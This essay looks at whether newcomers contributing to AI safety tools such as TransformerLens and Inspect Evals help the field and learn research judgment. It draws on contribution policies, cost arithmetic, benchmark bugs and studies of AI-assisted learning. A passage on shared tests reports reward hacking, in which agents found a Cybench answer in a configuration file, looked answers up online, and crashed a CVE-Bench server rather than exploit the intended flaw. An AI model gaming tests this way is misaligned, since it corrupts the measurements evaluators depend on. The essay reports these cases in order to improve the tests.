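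The new rule would change what a newcomer could do about the invented HellaSwag bug. In June they could have written the one-line fix, tested it and opened a pull request. In October they would run a strong model on perhaps 100 questions, upload the log, and open an issue pointing out that the recorded answer is always one letter after the right one. A maintainer would then write the fix or have an agent write it, though the newcomer would have done most of the thinking.

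### Drafting adapters with Claude

Working with agents is now part of contributing to TransformerLens. In April 2026, Larson was already building a Claude tool that would draft the foundation of an adapter from Hugging Face's name for the architecture. Larson called this a first step towards possibly automating adapter creation altogether.

If the tool works, it will take over most of what the project calls bookkeeping. For Heron, Claude would draft the map and the rules for reshaping weights, and the contributor would look for mistakes that cause no error message, such as swapped names for two MLP layers or a constant with the wrong value. A careful newcomer could do this, but would find it harder to choose names for the internal values of a model like Mamba, because that depends on what researchers will want to study.

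Larson also planned clearer error messages and a better display of why a new model's outputs differ from Hugging Face's. Both would help newcomers debug, but they would help agents too.

### Why Hugging Face asks newcomers not to use agents

By contrast, Hugging Face, whose model code the adapters wrap, asks first-time contributors to its Transformers library not to use coding agents. It says agents have overwhelmed the project with far more pull requests and comments than its maintainers can review. Maintainers will probably close pull requests that look agent-written without reviewing them, and they may block people who keep sending them.

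Hugging Face argues that someone who runs an agent and submits the result is only a middleman, because the maintainers could have run the agent themselves. By this argument, even a perfect patch is worth little to the maintainers, who would have to review it no matter who ran the agent.

A milder section of the same page says AI-assisted contributions are welcome from people who disclose the help, read every changed line, run the tests and agree the work with maintainers first. Together, the rules seem to mean that returning contributors may use agents, but newcomers are asked to make their first contribution without one.

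### Rules in other open-source projects

Most projects with a policy on AI are less strict. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) found such policies in 245 of the 2,000 most popular repositories it examined on GitHub, and added those of 36 well-known projects and organisations. Of the 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. Permission usually has conditions. A high level of human involvement, such as understanding, testing and explaining the change, is required by 67.3% of the policies, and 48.8% require contributors to disclose AI use.

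Hora and colleagues also counted the measures that projects take against low-quality AI submissions. The most common, with 91 cases, was closing pull requests with little or no review. Only nine restricted new or outside contributors, and three stopped accepting pull requests. Inspect Evals' September rule is therefore unusual, whatever the reason for it. The type checker Mypy has a narrower rule. Its maintainers close new contributors' pull requests if a language model wrote most of the content with little human input.

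Some projects reserve well-specified tasks for people. Two of the rule changes that Hora and colleagues recorded bar AI from issues that maintainers have labelled as easy and as having instructions. In *You can contribute if you*, Robles and German (2026) studied 209 projects and found six that keep good first issues for newcomers, including the compiler project LLVM and the browser Firefox. According to LLVM's policy, these issues are rarely urgent and exist to help people learn the code. LLVM's maintainers could presumably give many of them to an agent but have decided not to. Robles and German sought variety in their sample, so six in 209 isn't an estimate of how common this practice is.

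Of the 42 projects in Robles and German's sample that prohibit AI, 34 cite the burden on maintainers and 14 cite contributors' learning. Robles and German attribute the burden partly to the loss of a signal about contributors. Writing a plausible patch used to take effort, so a maintainer could assume that a stranger who sent one cared about the project. Even a weak patch suggested that mentoring its author might be worthwhile. Now that an agent can write the patch, its description and the replies to reviewers, the maintainer learns much less about the contributor.

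Bug reports are even harder to filter, because a maintainer can't run a test on a description. NumPy, SciPy and several other projects in Robles and German's sample accept AI-written code if the contributor discloses it, but not AI-written bug reports. Li, Chase and colleagues (2026) report in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* that the data-transfer tool curl stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026, after the valid share fell from above 15% to below 5%. By then the team was reading more than 20 reports for each real flaw, up from fewer than seven. Curl's maintainer blamed both AI-generated reports and worse human ones. Inspect Evals' request for logs addresses the same problem, because a maintainer can see the failure in a log before investigating it.

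Li and colleagues also run a yearly event in which newcomers and others solve issues for quantum computing projects, many of which have few maintainers. After the 2026 event, five of the ten maintainers who answered a survey reported more work than they had expected, compared with none of eight in 2023. Some said they spent time explaining why they had rejected poor submissions or finding out how contributors had used AI. These numbers are tiny, but they are consistent with the fall elsewhere on GitHub in the share of newcomers' pull requests that maintainers merge. The cause of that fall is unknown.

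A newcomer who uses an agent should read each project's disclosure rules, because the rules conflict between projects. The data-streaming project Kafka asks contributors to credit the tool in the commit message, while Requests, a Python library, requires them to remove any line that names an AI as co-author. The rules also change quickly. Of the 92 dedicated policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked, 84 dated from 2026, and about half had already changed at least once.

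### What maintainers still want from people

In discussing what agents can't do on their own, Hugging Face lists six kinds of help it values from people. The last two columns of the table are rough judgments, based partly on Hugging Face's complaints about agents.

| What Hugging Face asks for | Can a newcomer supply it? | Can an agent supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the bug before fixing it | Yes | Yes, but agents often trust the user's account of the bug |
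| Find the exact cause and the commit that introduced it | Usually, given time | Often, if someone asks for it |
| Keep the change small | Yes, if they read every line | Not reliably, as agents tend to add functions and comments |
| Run the relevant tests before asking for a review | Yes | Yes |
| Check whether other models have the same bug | Partly, since it takes some knowledge of the library | Partly, as agents often look only at the model in question |
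| Leave out fixes that don't matter | Rarely at first | Not reliably, as agents often fix bugs that never cause trouble in practice |

So a newcomer can supply four of the six from the start and part of a fifth, but an agent with the right instructions can supply most of these too. For example, Hugging Face recommends `git bisect` for finding the commit that introduced a bug. If a model's outputs were correct 1,000 commits ago and are wrong now, the command selects the version halfway between, the contributor tests it, and the result rules out half of the remaining commits. About ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Each step has a clear check, so an agent can do this as well as a person. A newcomer who does it is useful mainly because so many people submit patches without doing it.

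Knowing which problems matter is harder to automate than writing code, but newcomers usually lack this knowledge too. They can get some of it by using the tool. A researcher who tries to study a Qwen model offline and finds that TransformerLens still contacts Hugging Face has seen the bug interrupt real work, while an agent that finds a possible fault by reading the code has no such evidence. Bugs that newcomers have run into are therefore a better place to start than a list of open issues, which anyone can give to an agent.

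Newcomers can also look for what the existing checks miss. Li and colleagues describe a bug in Qiskit Aer, a simulator of quantum computers, that gave correct results for 64 quantum bits and wrong ones for 65 without raising an error. Of the circuit sizes they found in the tests of three quantum software libraries, including Qiskit, 98.9% were 20 quantum bits or smaller. An agent told only to make such tests pass has little reason to try a larger circuit. Similarly, tests that use a tiny model with random weights could miss that an adapter leaves out Heron's cap on logits. A newcomer who has read the original model's code would know about the cap, and could add a test that gives the adapter large logits and confirms that it caps them.

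Some maintainers value newcomers mostly for what they may contribute later. The programming language Zig bans AI contributions, and Robles and German explain that its team treats the review of a first pull request as an investment in a possible future contributor. Reviewing an agent's patch doesn't help develop one. For a safety tool with few maintainers, one more dependable contributor could be worth more than many merged patches. But about half of the newcomers in Tan and colleagues' sample never contributed to the same project again, so maintainers have good reason to look for signs of commitment before spending time on someone. Newcomers can show commitment by discussing a problem before writing any code. They can also answer reviewers in their own words, which more than a quarter of the policies in Hora and colleagues' collection already require.

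## How much does this work help the field?

Shared tools can matter a lot to safety research even if most individual contributions to them matter very little. A port to Inspect that nobody runs doesn't help the field, however good Inspect is. We also have much more evidence about the tools than about individual contributions.

### Who uses the tools

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, already had its own evaluation framework when it tried Inspect for three months. According to *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, the group expected that switching would give it less control over the design and a longer wait for new features, and that moving its old tests across might take weeks. It switched partly because Inspect would provide features that Apollo would have needed months to build, such as secure isolated environments for agents. Apollo had also found it painful to convert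 its tests into the formats its partners used.

This is good evidence, because Apollo wasn't asking for money and gave up software that worked. But Apollo was judging the framework and its core developers, who often answered complex questions within hours. Those developers also wrote most of the code. In Ecosyste.ms' count of pull requests to Inspect, two accounts in Allaire's name have 655, one other developer has 345, and nobody else has more than 75. In a June 2026 announcement, the UK AI Security Institute put the number of contributors at more than 240, so most of them probably made only a few changes each. A METR staff member quoted in the announcement called Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations.

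The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also uses Inspect. Under its earlier name, US AISI, it tested OpenAI's o1 on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from competitions. According to the joint report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the US team adapted the public code to use Inspect agents and fixed bugs in some of the challenges. Michael Schmatz of the UK institute credits the Inspect Evals version of Cybench, in a statement that Arcadia Impact published with its 2025 funding request. The government report confirms that the US team used Inspect, but it doesn't mention Inspect Evals, so it doesn't confirm that the team started from that version. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, cites the same tests as a use of benchmarks it had funded. The Inspect Evals version was at most one of several things that made the tests possible.

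Other staff at the UK institute said Inspect Evals helps their work. It let Sid Black's team test models on many more evaluations and so make more general claims, and Ole Jorgensen uses it to test hypotheses about new models quickly. These statements also come from the funding request, and people with a low opinion of the collection had little reason to send one. The institute's contract for that autumn, worth about £53,000, is more convincing evidence.

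A supporter of Meyer's 2025 funding request for TransformerLens wrote that more than 500 public repositories depended on the library, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and METR. Some of the 500 are probably abandoned projects or coursework. Published research is better evidence, and the TransformerLens README lists eight pieces that used the library, five of which have Nanda as an author. All eight date from 2023, so they show that the library was useful early on but are little evidence of its use today. ARENA, a training course for newcomers to the field, also teaches interpretability with TransformerLens.

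Download counts can overstate how many people use a tool. Ecosyste.ms recorded 1.94 million downloads of Inspect in one month of 2026, but some of these may come from automatic tests, which can download a package again each time they run. The same page lists no packages that depend on Inspect, although Inspect Evals does.

### What one port saves

Suppose a newcomer takes 60 hours to port Stockroom, the invented chemistry test, and a maintainer takes 10 hours to review it. Each researcher who uses the port saves 15 hours that they would have spent writing their own version. These numbers are assumptions, meant to be plausible for a simple test. The hours the field gains are then

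15u − 70

where u is the number of users. With four users the port has cost 10 hours more than it saved, and the fifth user puts it 5 hours ahead.

The maintainers might also decline the port after reviewing it. If the chance of a merge is p, and nobody uses an unmerged port, the expected gain is 15pu − 70 hours. The table shows the results.

| Chance of a merge | 2 users | 5 users | 10 users | 30 users |
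|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −40 | +5 | +80 | +380 |
| 80% | −46 | −10 | +50 | +290 |
| 40% | −58 | −40 | −10 | +110 |

The bottom row is close to the merge rate Hoshikawa and colleagues found for newcomers in the most recent year of their study. At that rate, the port needs twelve users. Inspect Evals no longer merges new ports, so p is now the chance that researchers find the port in the register and trust it enough to use it.

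The number of users matters most but is the hardest to find out. Arcadia Impact named organisations that use the collection, but didn't say how many people run each test. A few well-known tests probably have many users, while others have almost none.

The account also values everyone's time equally. If an hour of a researcher's or maintainer's time is worth three of a newcomer's, the port takes the equivalent of 90 newcomer hours and saves 45 per user, so it breaks even with two users. This is a strong argument for having newcomers do the work.

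Upkeep, however, adds to the time a port takes. In autumn 2025 the maintainers expected to have about 45 hours a week for 90 evaluations, or 26 hours a year for each, including time spent reviewing new ones. If upkeep alone takes 10 hours a year and the port lasts three years, the total time rises from 70 hours to 100, and the port needs a seventh user.

A newcomer can help the field more by choosing work that already has users. Suppose reporting and fixing the HellaSwag bug takes four hours, and each user would otherwise lose two hours trying to explain a score below chance. The fix makes up for the time it took once it has helped two users, and HellaSwag is well known enough to have more than that. Larson wrote in April 2026 that a handful of frequently requested models still lacked TransformerLens adapters. Writing one of those is a better choice than adding an architecture that nobody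 has asked for.

Some contributions make many tests available at once. One of the Meridian Labs packages based on Duong's code lets Inspect run tests from Harbor, another evaluation framework. As of November 2026, Inspect Evals directs people to this package for well-known coding tests such as Terminal-Bench 2.0. Nobody has to port those tests one by one any more, but this also removes some work that a newcomer might have done.

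Companies can train on a test, so saving hours on it is a benefit only if the test does more good than harm. In a reply to *Fit testing AI benchmarking*, Bailey suggests asking, before you publish a test, whether you would be happy for companies to train on it.

### Do users trust the port?

The 15-hour figure holds only if users can run the port without checking it first. In September 2025 Arcadia Impact collected detailed feedback from six staff at the UK institute and two at CAISI. Some didn't trust the implementations and ran their own quality checks, which wasted time and duplicated others' work. They had encountered tests that crashed, tools with the wrong settings, and undetected reward hacking. Users also found it hard to change a test without editing its source code, or to run it on hundreds of machines at once.

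If each user spends 10 hours checking the port, the port saves them only 5 hours and needs 14 users to break even. A review that everyone trusted would be an excellent use of a maintainer's time, since it would take 10 hours once and save every user 10 hours. But these complaints date from when maintainers still reviewed every port, so review alone clearly wasn't enough.

A contributor can shorten each user's check by publishing evidence with the port, including the full logs, the gold solver's score and an answer-by-answer comparison with the original code. If that cuts the check to two hours, the port breaks even with the sixth user. Abbas and colleagues propose a similar measure for the whole field, a shared database of trusted results, because organisations waste computing power by reproducing the same scores separately.

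Porting a test carefully can also uncover faults in the original. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that a team ran reference solutions through the tests it was converting. In SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real programming problems, 15 reference solutions were invalid and nine exceeded the time limit. Someone who only ran models on the benchmark would not have noticed these faults.

### Old tests stop telling models apart

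A port also loses users as models improve. In May 2026 CAISI compared four models, which scored between 87% and 96% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. The standard error at 90% is about 2 points, which is too large to tell apart the two models that scored 90% and 91%. The same models scored between 41% and 78% on PortBench, CAISI's own private test.

By May, CAISI had also replaced Cybench with a new test of 285 difficult hacking challenges. A few months earlier, Cybench scores had still ranged from 16.7% to 73.5% in its evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. If Stockroom attracts five users a year and becomes too easy after one year, it saves barely more work than it took to build.

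Old tests remain useful for checking that a model is set up correctly. CAISI confirmed that it could reproduce the developer's published score on GPQA-Diamond before it trusted its own results for DeepSeek V4. A wrong setting would probably have lowered the score, and a test can reveal that even if it doesn't separate the best models. Arcadia Impact lists the same use for Inspect Evals. A port used this way needs to be correct and to have a published score to compare with, and a newcomer can provide both.

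Newcomers will find it harder to help with the tests that currently matter most, because some are private and outsiders can't port them. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 looked about as capable as models released two months earlier. On CAISI's wider set, which included private tests, it came out about eight months behind.

### One error in many studies

When many groups use the same code, they also share its mistakes. Abbas and colleagues raised this risk about their own collection, and there are now plenty of examples elsewhere. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) describes one in a popular evaluation library's version of BBQ, a test of social bias. The code wrongly assumed that the "unknown" answers were always at certain positions in a list, so it misclassified more than 8,000 items without any error message.

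*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found four such errors in the software that ran the tests for actively maintained public leaderboards. The errors were large enough to change the rankings. One doubled the reported cost of some agents on a leaderboard that others had praised for its standard cost reporting. Chemistry has the same problem. According to *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (2026), researchers who identify molecules with AI often copy components from earlier projects, and the components' undocumented default settings have inflated later results.

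Ports seem especially prone to mistakes. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) audited 34 tasks from a collection that included many rewritten in a shared format, and confirmed defects in at least 12. Two bugs in shared grading code affected 13 tasks. One grader ran the agent's program twice, and the other mishandled special characters.

Separate ports have errors too, and they make results harder to compare. *Rollout Cards* (2026) gives the example of a model that hedges its answer to a GPQA question. Of three existing implementations of the benchmark, one would probably mark the answer correct and the other two would not.

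As a rough calculation, suppose ten groups use Stockroom, any port has a 10% chance of a serious bug, and each group has a 20% chance of noticing a bug in the code it runs. If every group writes its own port, each has an 8% chance of ending up with a bug it never notices. If they share a port, the chance that all ten miss a bug is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the chance of an unnoticed bug falls to about 1%. But if that happens, all ten groups get the same wrong answer, and their agreement looks like confirmation.

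This advantage depends on users looking for bugs. If each group has only a 1% chance of noticing, the figures are 9.9% for separate ports and 9.0% for a shared one, a small improvement. People are least likely to notice bugs that produce believable scores. The quality checks that users resent therefore make sharing safe, and it would be a mistake for everyone to stop doing them.

A fix to a shared test can reach everyone who updates, and agents' logs are a good place to look for flaws. CAISI discovered that agents had found the answer to a Cybench challenge that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. Hamin and Edelman (2025) searched CAISI's old logs with an AI tool and estimate that agents cheated successfully in at least 0.3% of Cybench runs by finding answers online. The figure was 4.8% for CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, where some agents crashed the server instead of exploiting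 the intended weakness. CVE-Bench's developers had since closed several loopholes, and CAISI planned to adopt their changes.

### Would somebody else have done it?

A maintainer might have ported Stockroom without the newcomer. If the port would have taken the maintainer 20 hours, and reviewing the newcomer's code takes 10, the newcomer's 60 hours of work save the maintainer 10. The newcomer can't take credit for the hours the port saves its users, who would have had it either way.

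The newcomer adds more if nobody else would have ported the test until much later. Suppose ten researchers a year want the test and somebody else would have ported it in six months. The newcomer's version helps the five who need it before then, saving them 75 hours in total, and spares the other person the work. Such delays were probably usual in 2025, when the maintainers didn't have time to answer every bug report promptly.

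Coding agents reduce both the time a port takes and the time it saves. If an agent cuts the newcomer's work from 60 hours to 15, the port takes 25 hours including review, and two users are enough to recover that time. But users have agents too, and if a researcher could make a private port with one in four hours, a shared port saves each user only four hours and again needs seven users to recover the time spent on it.

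Seven private ports would probably differ in small ways, as the GPQA implementations do, so their scores wouldn't be comparable. As code gets easier to write, I expect comparable scores to become the main reason to share a port. The newcomer would then contribute mostly by checking the port.

### What funders have paid for

Nanda has funded work on both TransformerLens and Inspect Evals. In a comment on Meyer's request, Nanda argued that open tools speed up research outside the big organisations, and reported often hearing complaints about the problem Meyer wanted to fix. Nanda also declared a conflict of interest, having created TransformerLens and run projects that would benefit. For Inspect Evals, Nanda provided the last $20,000 of the $50,000 that Arcadia Impact needed. Evaluations weren't Nanda's field, and Nanda relied partly on the endorsements in the request, so the grant adds little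 independent evidence that the work is useful.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, knows evaluations better. Hobbhahn gave $10,000 after seeing people port several evaluations competently or substantially improve existing ones, and thought the project deserved hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars from a large funder. Nanda agreed that a larger funder should take over.

Hobbhahn also gave Duong $10,000 to work on Inspect, and another $10,000 when the first month went well. That comes to about $360 for each of Duong's 56 merged pull requests. The cost was that low only because Duong worked unpaid for most of the time. At the $15,000 a month Duong had hoped for, seven months would have cost $105,000, or almost $1,900 per pull request.

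Money for maintenance has been harder to find. According to Abbas and colleagues, Open Philanthropy supported the volunteer groups that added evaluations, while the UK institute paid for maintenance. The collection could therefore grow without any increase in its maintenance budget. In autumn 2025 Arcadia Impact wrote that it had no time to find and fix quality problems before users ran into them. This shortage probably causes some of the distrust that makes users repeat each other's checks.

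## Does it build research judgment or only engineering skill?

Porting a test that few researchers will use could still be worthwhile if it teaches the newcomer to do research. The newcomer spends weeks debugging code, reading a paper closely and working out why two scores differ, all of which researchers do too. But researchers also choose what to study and decide when to give up, and a well-specified task mostly settles both in advance.

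### How soon the feedback comes

Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, sorts research skills by how quickly people get feedback on them. Writing and debugging an experiment gives feedback within minutes or hours. Feedback on learning a field's concepts, exploring without getting stuck and writing up results takes days. It takes weeks to learn whether you ran the right experiments or should have changed direction, and months to learn whether your idea was good. Nanda advises newcomers to learn the skills in roughly that order, because people improve fastest where they get the most feedback.

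The table places the tasks from earlier sections on this scale. The placements are rough, since Nanda had research projects in mind.

| Task | Minutes to hours | Days | Weeks | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug | Reproduce the bug in a test | Little | Nothing | Nothing |
| Writing an architecture adapter | Find the first hook where two versions differ | Learn how an unfamiliar model works | Very little | Nothing |
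| Porting an evaluation | Debug the solver and scorer | Understand a paper's method and write a report | Choose which discrepancies to pursue | Nothing |
| Changing training code | Compare losses step by step | Understand the optimizer and schedule | Decide whether a change justifies dozens of test runs | Nothing |
| Writing a new evaluation | Debug the task | Design the scoring | Rework or drop a task that confuses its testers | Find something worth measuring |

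Most of the work is in the first two columns, which is where Nanda would have a newcomer start. Some of the fast skills also have a part that is slow to learn. Anyone can see that a program has crashed, but learning to notice that a model has been receiving slightly wrong tokens takes much longer. A contributor could practice this on the two Heron models, which need different tokenizer settings.

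### Doubting a result

Tooling work is good practice in finding out why two results differ. Suppose a port of Stockroom scores 72% on 246 questions, while the paper reported 80% on all 1,000. Sampling error alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time, so the contributor should look for another cause. Perhaps a length limit cuts off some replies, or the scorer misses answers in an unusual format. The model's developer may also have changed the model since the paper came out.

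Each explanation predicts something different. If the length limit is to blame, some of the failed replies will stop in mid-sentence. If the scorer is at fault, some will contain the right letter. The contributor can check both for free by reading twenty failures. If the model has changed, the paper's own code should now also give about 72%. Checking this means getting the old code working and paying for more answers, so it makes sense to read the failures first.

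This applies, on a small scale, Nanda's advice to list the ways any research claim could be false and turn them into experiments. The 64-bit check on an adapter does the same.

However, the contributor practises only half of the skill. They start to doubt their port when its score differs from the published one, and they usually stop when the scores match. A researcher with a new result has no published score to compare it with, and most needs to doubt the results that look good. Nanda warns that exciting results are more likely than dull ones to be false. Someone who has ported ten evaluations knows how to investigate a mismatch but may never have questioned a matching score, even though a faulty port can meet the 5% rule by luck.

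They can practise the other half by questioning the benchmark itself. Suppose the contributor notices that the correct option in Stockroom's questions is often the longest. They could write a solver that always picks the longest option and never calls a model. Random guessing would score 25%. If this solver scores 55%, a model could earn much of its 80% without knowing any chemistry. Porting a benchmark doesn't require this test, so a contributor who runs it has designed a small experiment of their own, and has probably learned something that the benchmark's creators missed.

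Reading logs offers similar practice. When an agent fails a task, somebody has to decide whether the task was too hard or a software problem caused the failure. An automatic log reader can now do much of this, but a newcomer could label twenty logs before looking at the program's labels, then work out which label is right wherever the two differ.

### Choosing the question and deciding to stop

In most tooling work, someone else has chosen the question. In 2025, the maintainers of Inspect Evals kept a roadmap of newly published evaluations, listing each one's difficulty score and the abilities it tested. As Abbas and colleagues explain, they favoured tests that filled gaps in the collection and could still tell the best models apart, and they preferred agent tasks to simple questions. They opened issues for the tests they most wanted. Volunteers who picked up these issues saw what the maintainers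 had decided but took no part in judging what the collection lacked.

Since the collection became a register in May 2026, contributors have had to make more of this choice themselves, with little feedback. Automatic checks cover whether an evaluation works, but contributors find out whether anyone wanted it only if researchers start using it, perhaps months later.

A mentor can give an opinion much sooner. Nanda suggests that newcomers rate their own ideas out of ten before seeing a mentor's ratings, then ask about the biggest disagreements. Someone porting a paper could do this with a maintainer who had the time. They can also practise alone by reading only the paper's introduction and predicting the method and main result before reading on. Nanda recommends this exercise for any paper, and they have to read this one closely anyway.

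Tooling work gives even less practice in deciding when to drop an approach or a project. Nanda's rule of thumb is to try another approach after five hours without learning anything new, and to think seriously about changing projects after two days. For longer projects, Nanda recommends sprints of one or two weeks and moving on after each unless the project looks really promising.

These rules would be bad advice for somebody writing an adapter. The two versions of the model should give the same outputs, so a mismatch not due to rounding has some other cause, and a contributor who keeps looking will probably find it. In research, the effect you are looking for may not exist. A newcomer who succeeded by persisting in each of their first few projects could learn to persist too long.

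Small research projects also give people many more decisions to make. In three weeks, someone doing three-day research projects would choose five questions and decide five times whether the answer was worth pursuing, while someone working on a port would choose a project once. Many of the small projects would lead nowhere, but Nanda expects that and treats them as throwaway work.

Writing a test from scratch comes closer to research, since people who wrote tasks for METR's bounty had to decide what was worth measuring and soon heard whether METR agreed. But that bounty has closed, and few other tooling tasks let contributors make such a choice and get quick feedback on it.

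### Nanda's advice and BlueDot's

In September 2025, Nanda advised people who want to do interpretability research to spend at most a month (about 200 working hours) on the basics, then learn by doing research, starting with two to four weeks of projects that take one to five days each. They don't need good ideas of their own yet, and Nanda suggests reproducing a result from a paper and extending it a little. All of Nanda's suggested starter projects are small pieces of research, and none is a contribution to a library.

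BlueDot lists three starter projects for software engineers who have taken its technical course, each meant to take 20 to 40 hours. The first is to fix two to five good first issues in a safety tool. The second is to replicate one finding and add a small change, which is close to what Nanda recommends. The third is to try to run a paper's published code and repair whatever breaks. BlueDot presents these as alternatives and describes only the second as a way to get closer to research.

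Nanda and BlueDot disagree less than the two lists suggest, because Nanda is advising people who want to become researchers, while BlueDot is advising experienced engineers who want to find out where their skills are useful. BlueDot also warns that good research taste takes months to develop and tells engineers not to worry about making a new discovery.

BlueDot's third project may exercise more judgment than fixing issues does, because newcomers have to decide which paper's code is worth repairing. That is a research decision, and a newcomer who picks from a list of good first issues doesn't make it. One reader objected that choosing the paper could use up much of the week, since the code has to be broken enough to need work but not so broken that the job becomes too big.

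Nanda also gives would-be researchers a strong case for working on tools, since insufficient engineering skill is one of the most common reasons Nanda's team turns down promising researchers. Nanda has little advice on improving it beyond working in large, complicated codebases and programming alongside more experienced people. TransformerLens is a fairly large codebase that anyone can read, and its maintainers review proposed changes.

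A physics student who has only run experiments in notebooks could learn a lot from writing an adapter. An engineer with ten years' experience would learn about transformers but otherwise mostly practise skills they already had, and would probably gain more judgment from five small research projects. Yet experienced engineers find tooling easiest to start.

### What became of contributors

Duong began by fixing open issues in TransformerLens for a four-week project on BlueDot's March 2024 alignment course. Duong described this as contributing to open source for the first time in a short post that July, *Fixing open issues in TransformerLens* (Duong, 2024). Duong went on to maintain SAELens and two related tools, then spent seven months on the Inspect projects.

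Duong kept building tools, apparently by choice. In the funding request for the Inspect work, Duong listed four goals: two improvements to Inspect, testing a career as a software engineer for evaluations, and building career capital. None was about research, and Duong planned to build more features next. Fisher, the volunteer whom Inspect Evals later hired, also stayed in engineering.

Joseph Bloom did move into research leadership. Bloom used to maintain TransformerLens, wrote SAELens, and now heads model transparency work at the UK AI Security Institute, according to the profile *Joseph Bloom* on the website of MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors. But Bloom also took the ARENA course, went through MATS with Nanda as mentor, and independently researched the insides of decision transformers, which choose actions instead of words. Any of these could have taught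 research judgment. The research may also have partly led to the tools, since studying sparse autoencoders requires software.

Some people move from research into tools, or do both at once. Bailey went through MATS and worked as a research engineer at the UK institute before becoming Inspect Evals' technical lead. Tania Sadhani worked on the same team 10 to 15 hours a week in 2025, according to Arcadia Impact, while researching interpretability for an honours degree.

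Before porting the moral reasoning test, McKenna, a former iOS engineer, had taken two technical courses and applied for half a dozen fellowships and courses. Many of the applications required essays about research papers. McKenna enjoyed only one of the essays, took that as a sign that research wouldn't suit, and decided to stop applying and contribute to more open-source projects. The essays were a quicker test of whether research would suit McKenna than the port, which mostly confirmed that McKenna was good at building software.

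There is much less evidence about people who stop contributing. GitHub doesn't record whether the many newcomers who contribute only once go on to become researchers, find other work or lose interest.

The histories above come mostly from funding requests, staff profiles and a showcase of BlueDot's top projects, all of which favour people who did well. Suppose 200 newcomers each fix an issue in a safety tool and five of them later get jobs in the field. Their stories would be encouraging, but if five out of every 200 similar people who did something else also got such jobs, fixing the issue made no difference to their chances. A fair test would randomly assign people on a course to tooling tasks or small research projects. A year later, researchers would grade their proposals for new projects without knowing who had done which.

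### What does a contributor learn when an agent does the work?

Several of these people started before coding agents could write an adapter. The best evidence on how AI help affects learning comes from a randomised experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). It recruited 52 developers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. One was a timer that printed every second while other functions ran, and the other fetched records and handled missing ones. Half had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

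The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. That is about 15 percentage points, though Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%, and Anthropic's summary of the experiment reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

The largest gap was on debugging questions. Developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had at least seven years of coding experience. The developers without AI did better at every level of experience, so the result may also apply to experienced engineers who are new to safety tools.

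Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of people using the assistant and found six patterns:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
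| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, about the same as those who had no AI, while the other 12 averaged 33%. These groups are small, and people who ask about concepts may be better programmers, so the table can't show that asking questions protects learning.

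Other experiments have found similar results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask AI for help. They asked more often when each request cost less. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, and their assisted results overstated how well they could do alone. People who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more.

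The loss also lasts longer than the session. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used AI scored 89% on a set of coding tasks and students who didn't scored 69%, but those without AI did better on a quiz about the code they had written. The quiz gap was the same 48 hours later, when 12 of the 29 students who had used AI couldn't recall a single line of their code, compared with one of the 26 who hadn't.

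None of these experiments measured research judgment, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that the evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning on a large scale. But debugging suffered most in the Trio experiment, and it is the part of tooling work that gives the most practice in judgment. A contributor who asks an agent to explain Stockroom's missing 8 points may get a correct port without doing any of the investigation. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because people using a chat assistant at least had to think about what to ask.

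On the other hand, an agent saves time that a newcomer could spend on harder decisions. If it cuts a port from 60 hours to 15, the newcomer has 45 hours to test whether Stockroom really measures chemistry, or to decide which of several benchmarks is worth porting. That would teach more judgment than debugging a scorer by hand. Someone who uses the 45 hours to give the agent three more issues will learn very little from any of them.

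Li and colleagues advise people working on introductory issues to develop an approach before asking AI for code, and then to use its feedback to revise their own work. They also suggest a follow-up task without AI to test whether the contributor can apply what they learned. For the Heron adapter, a newcomer could list every way the model differs from Llama, have an agent make its own list, and check the model's code wherever the lists disagree. Nanda similarly advises people learning a new library to try writing the code themselves first and use a language model when they get stuck.

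### What a merged pull request tells an employer

AI has also made it harder to judge a contributor's skill from merged code. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work yet differ in the skill they have acquired. The study follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice site, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use in practice records went with slower improvement for most users, but not for those who had qualified for the major student programming contests. This fits the idea that contests without AI select people who use it to support their practice rather than replace it. An employer who looks only at merged pull requests can't separate the two groups this way.

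A promise not to use AI isn't a reliable filter either. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Around 25% still did after clearer instructions.

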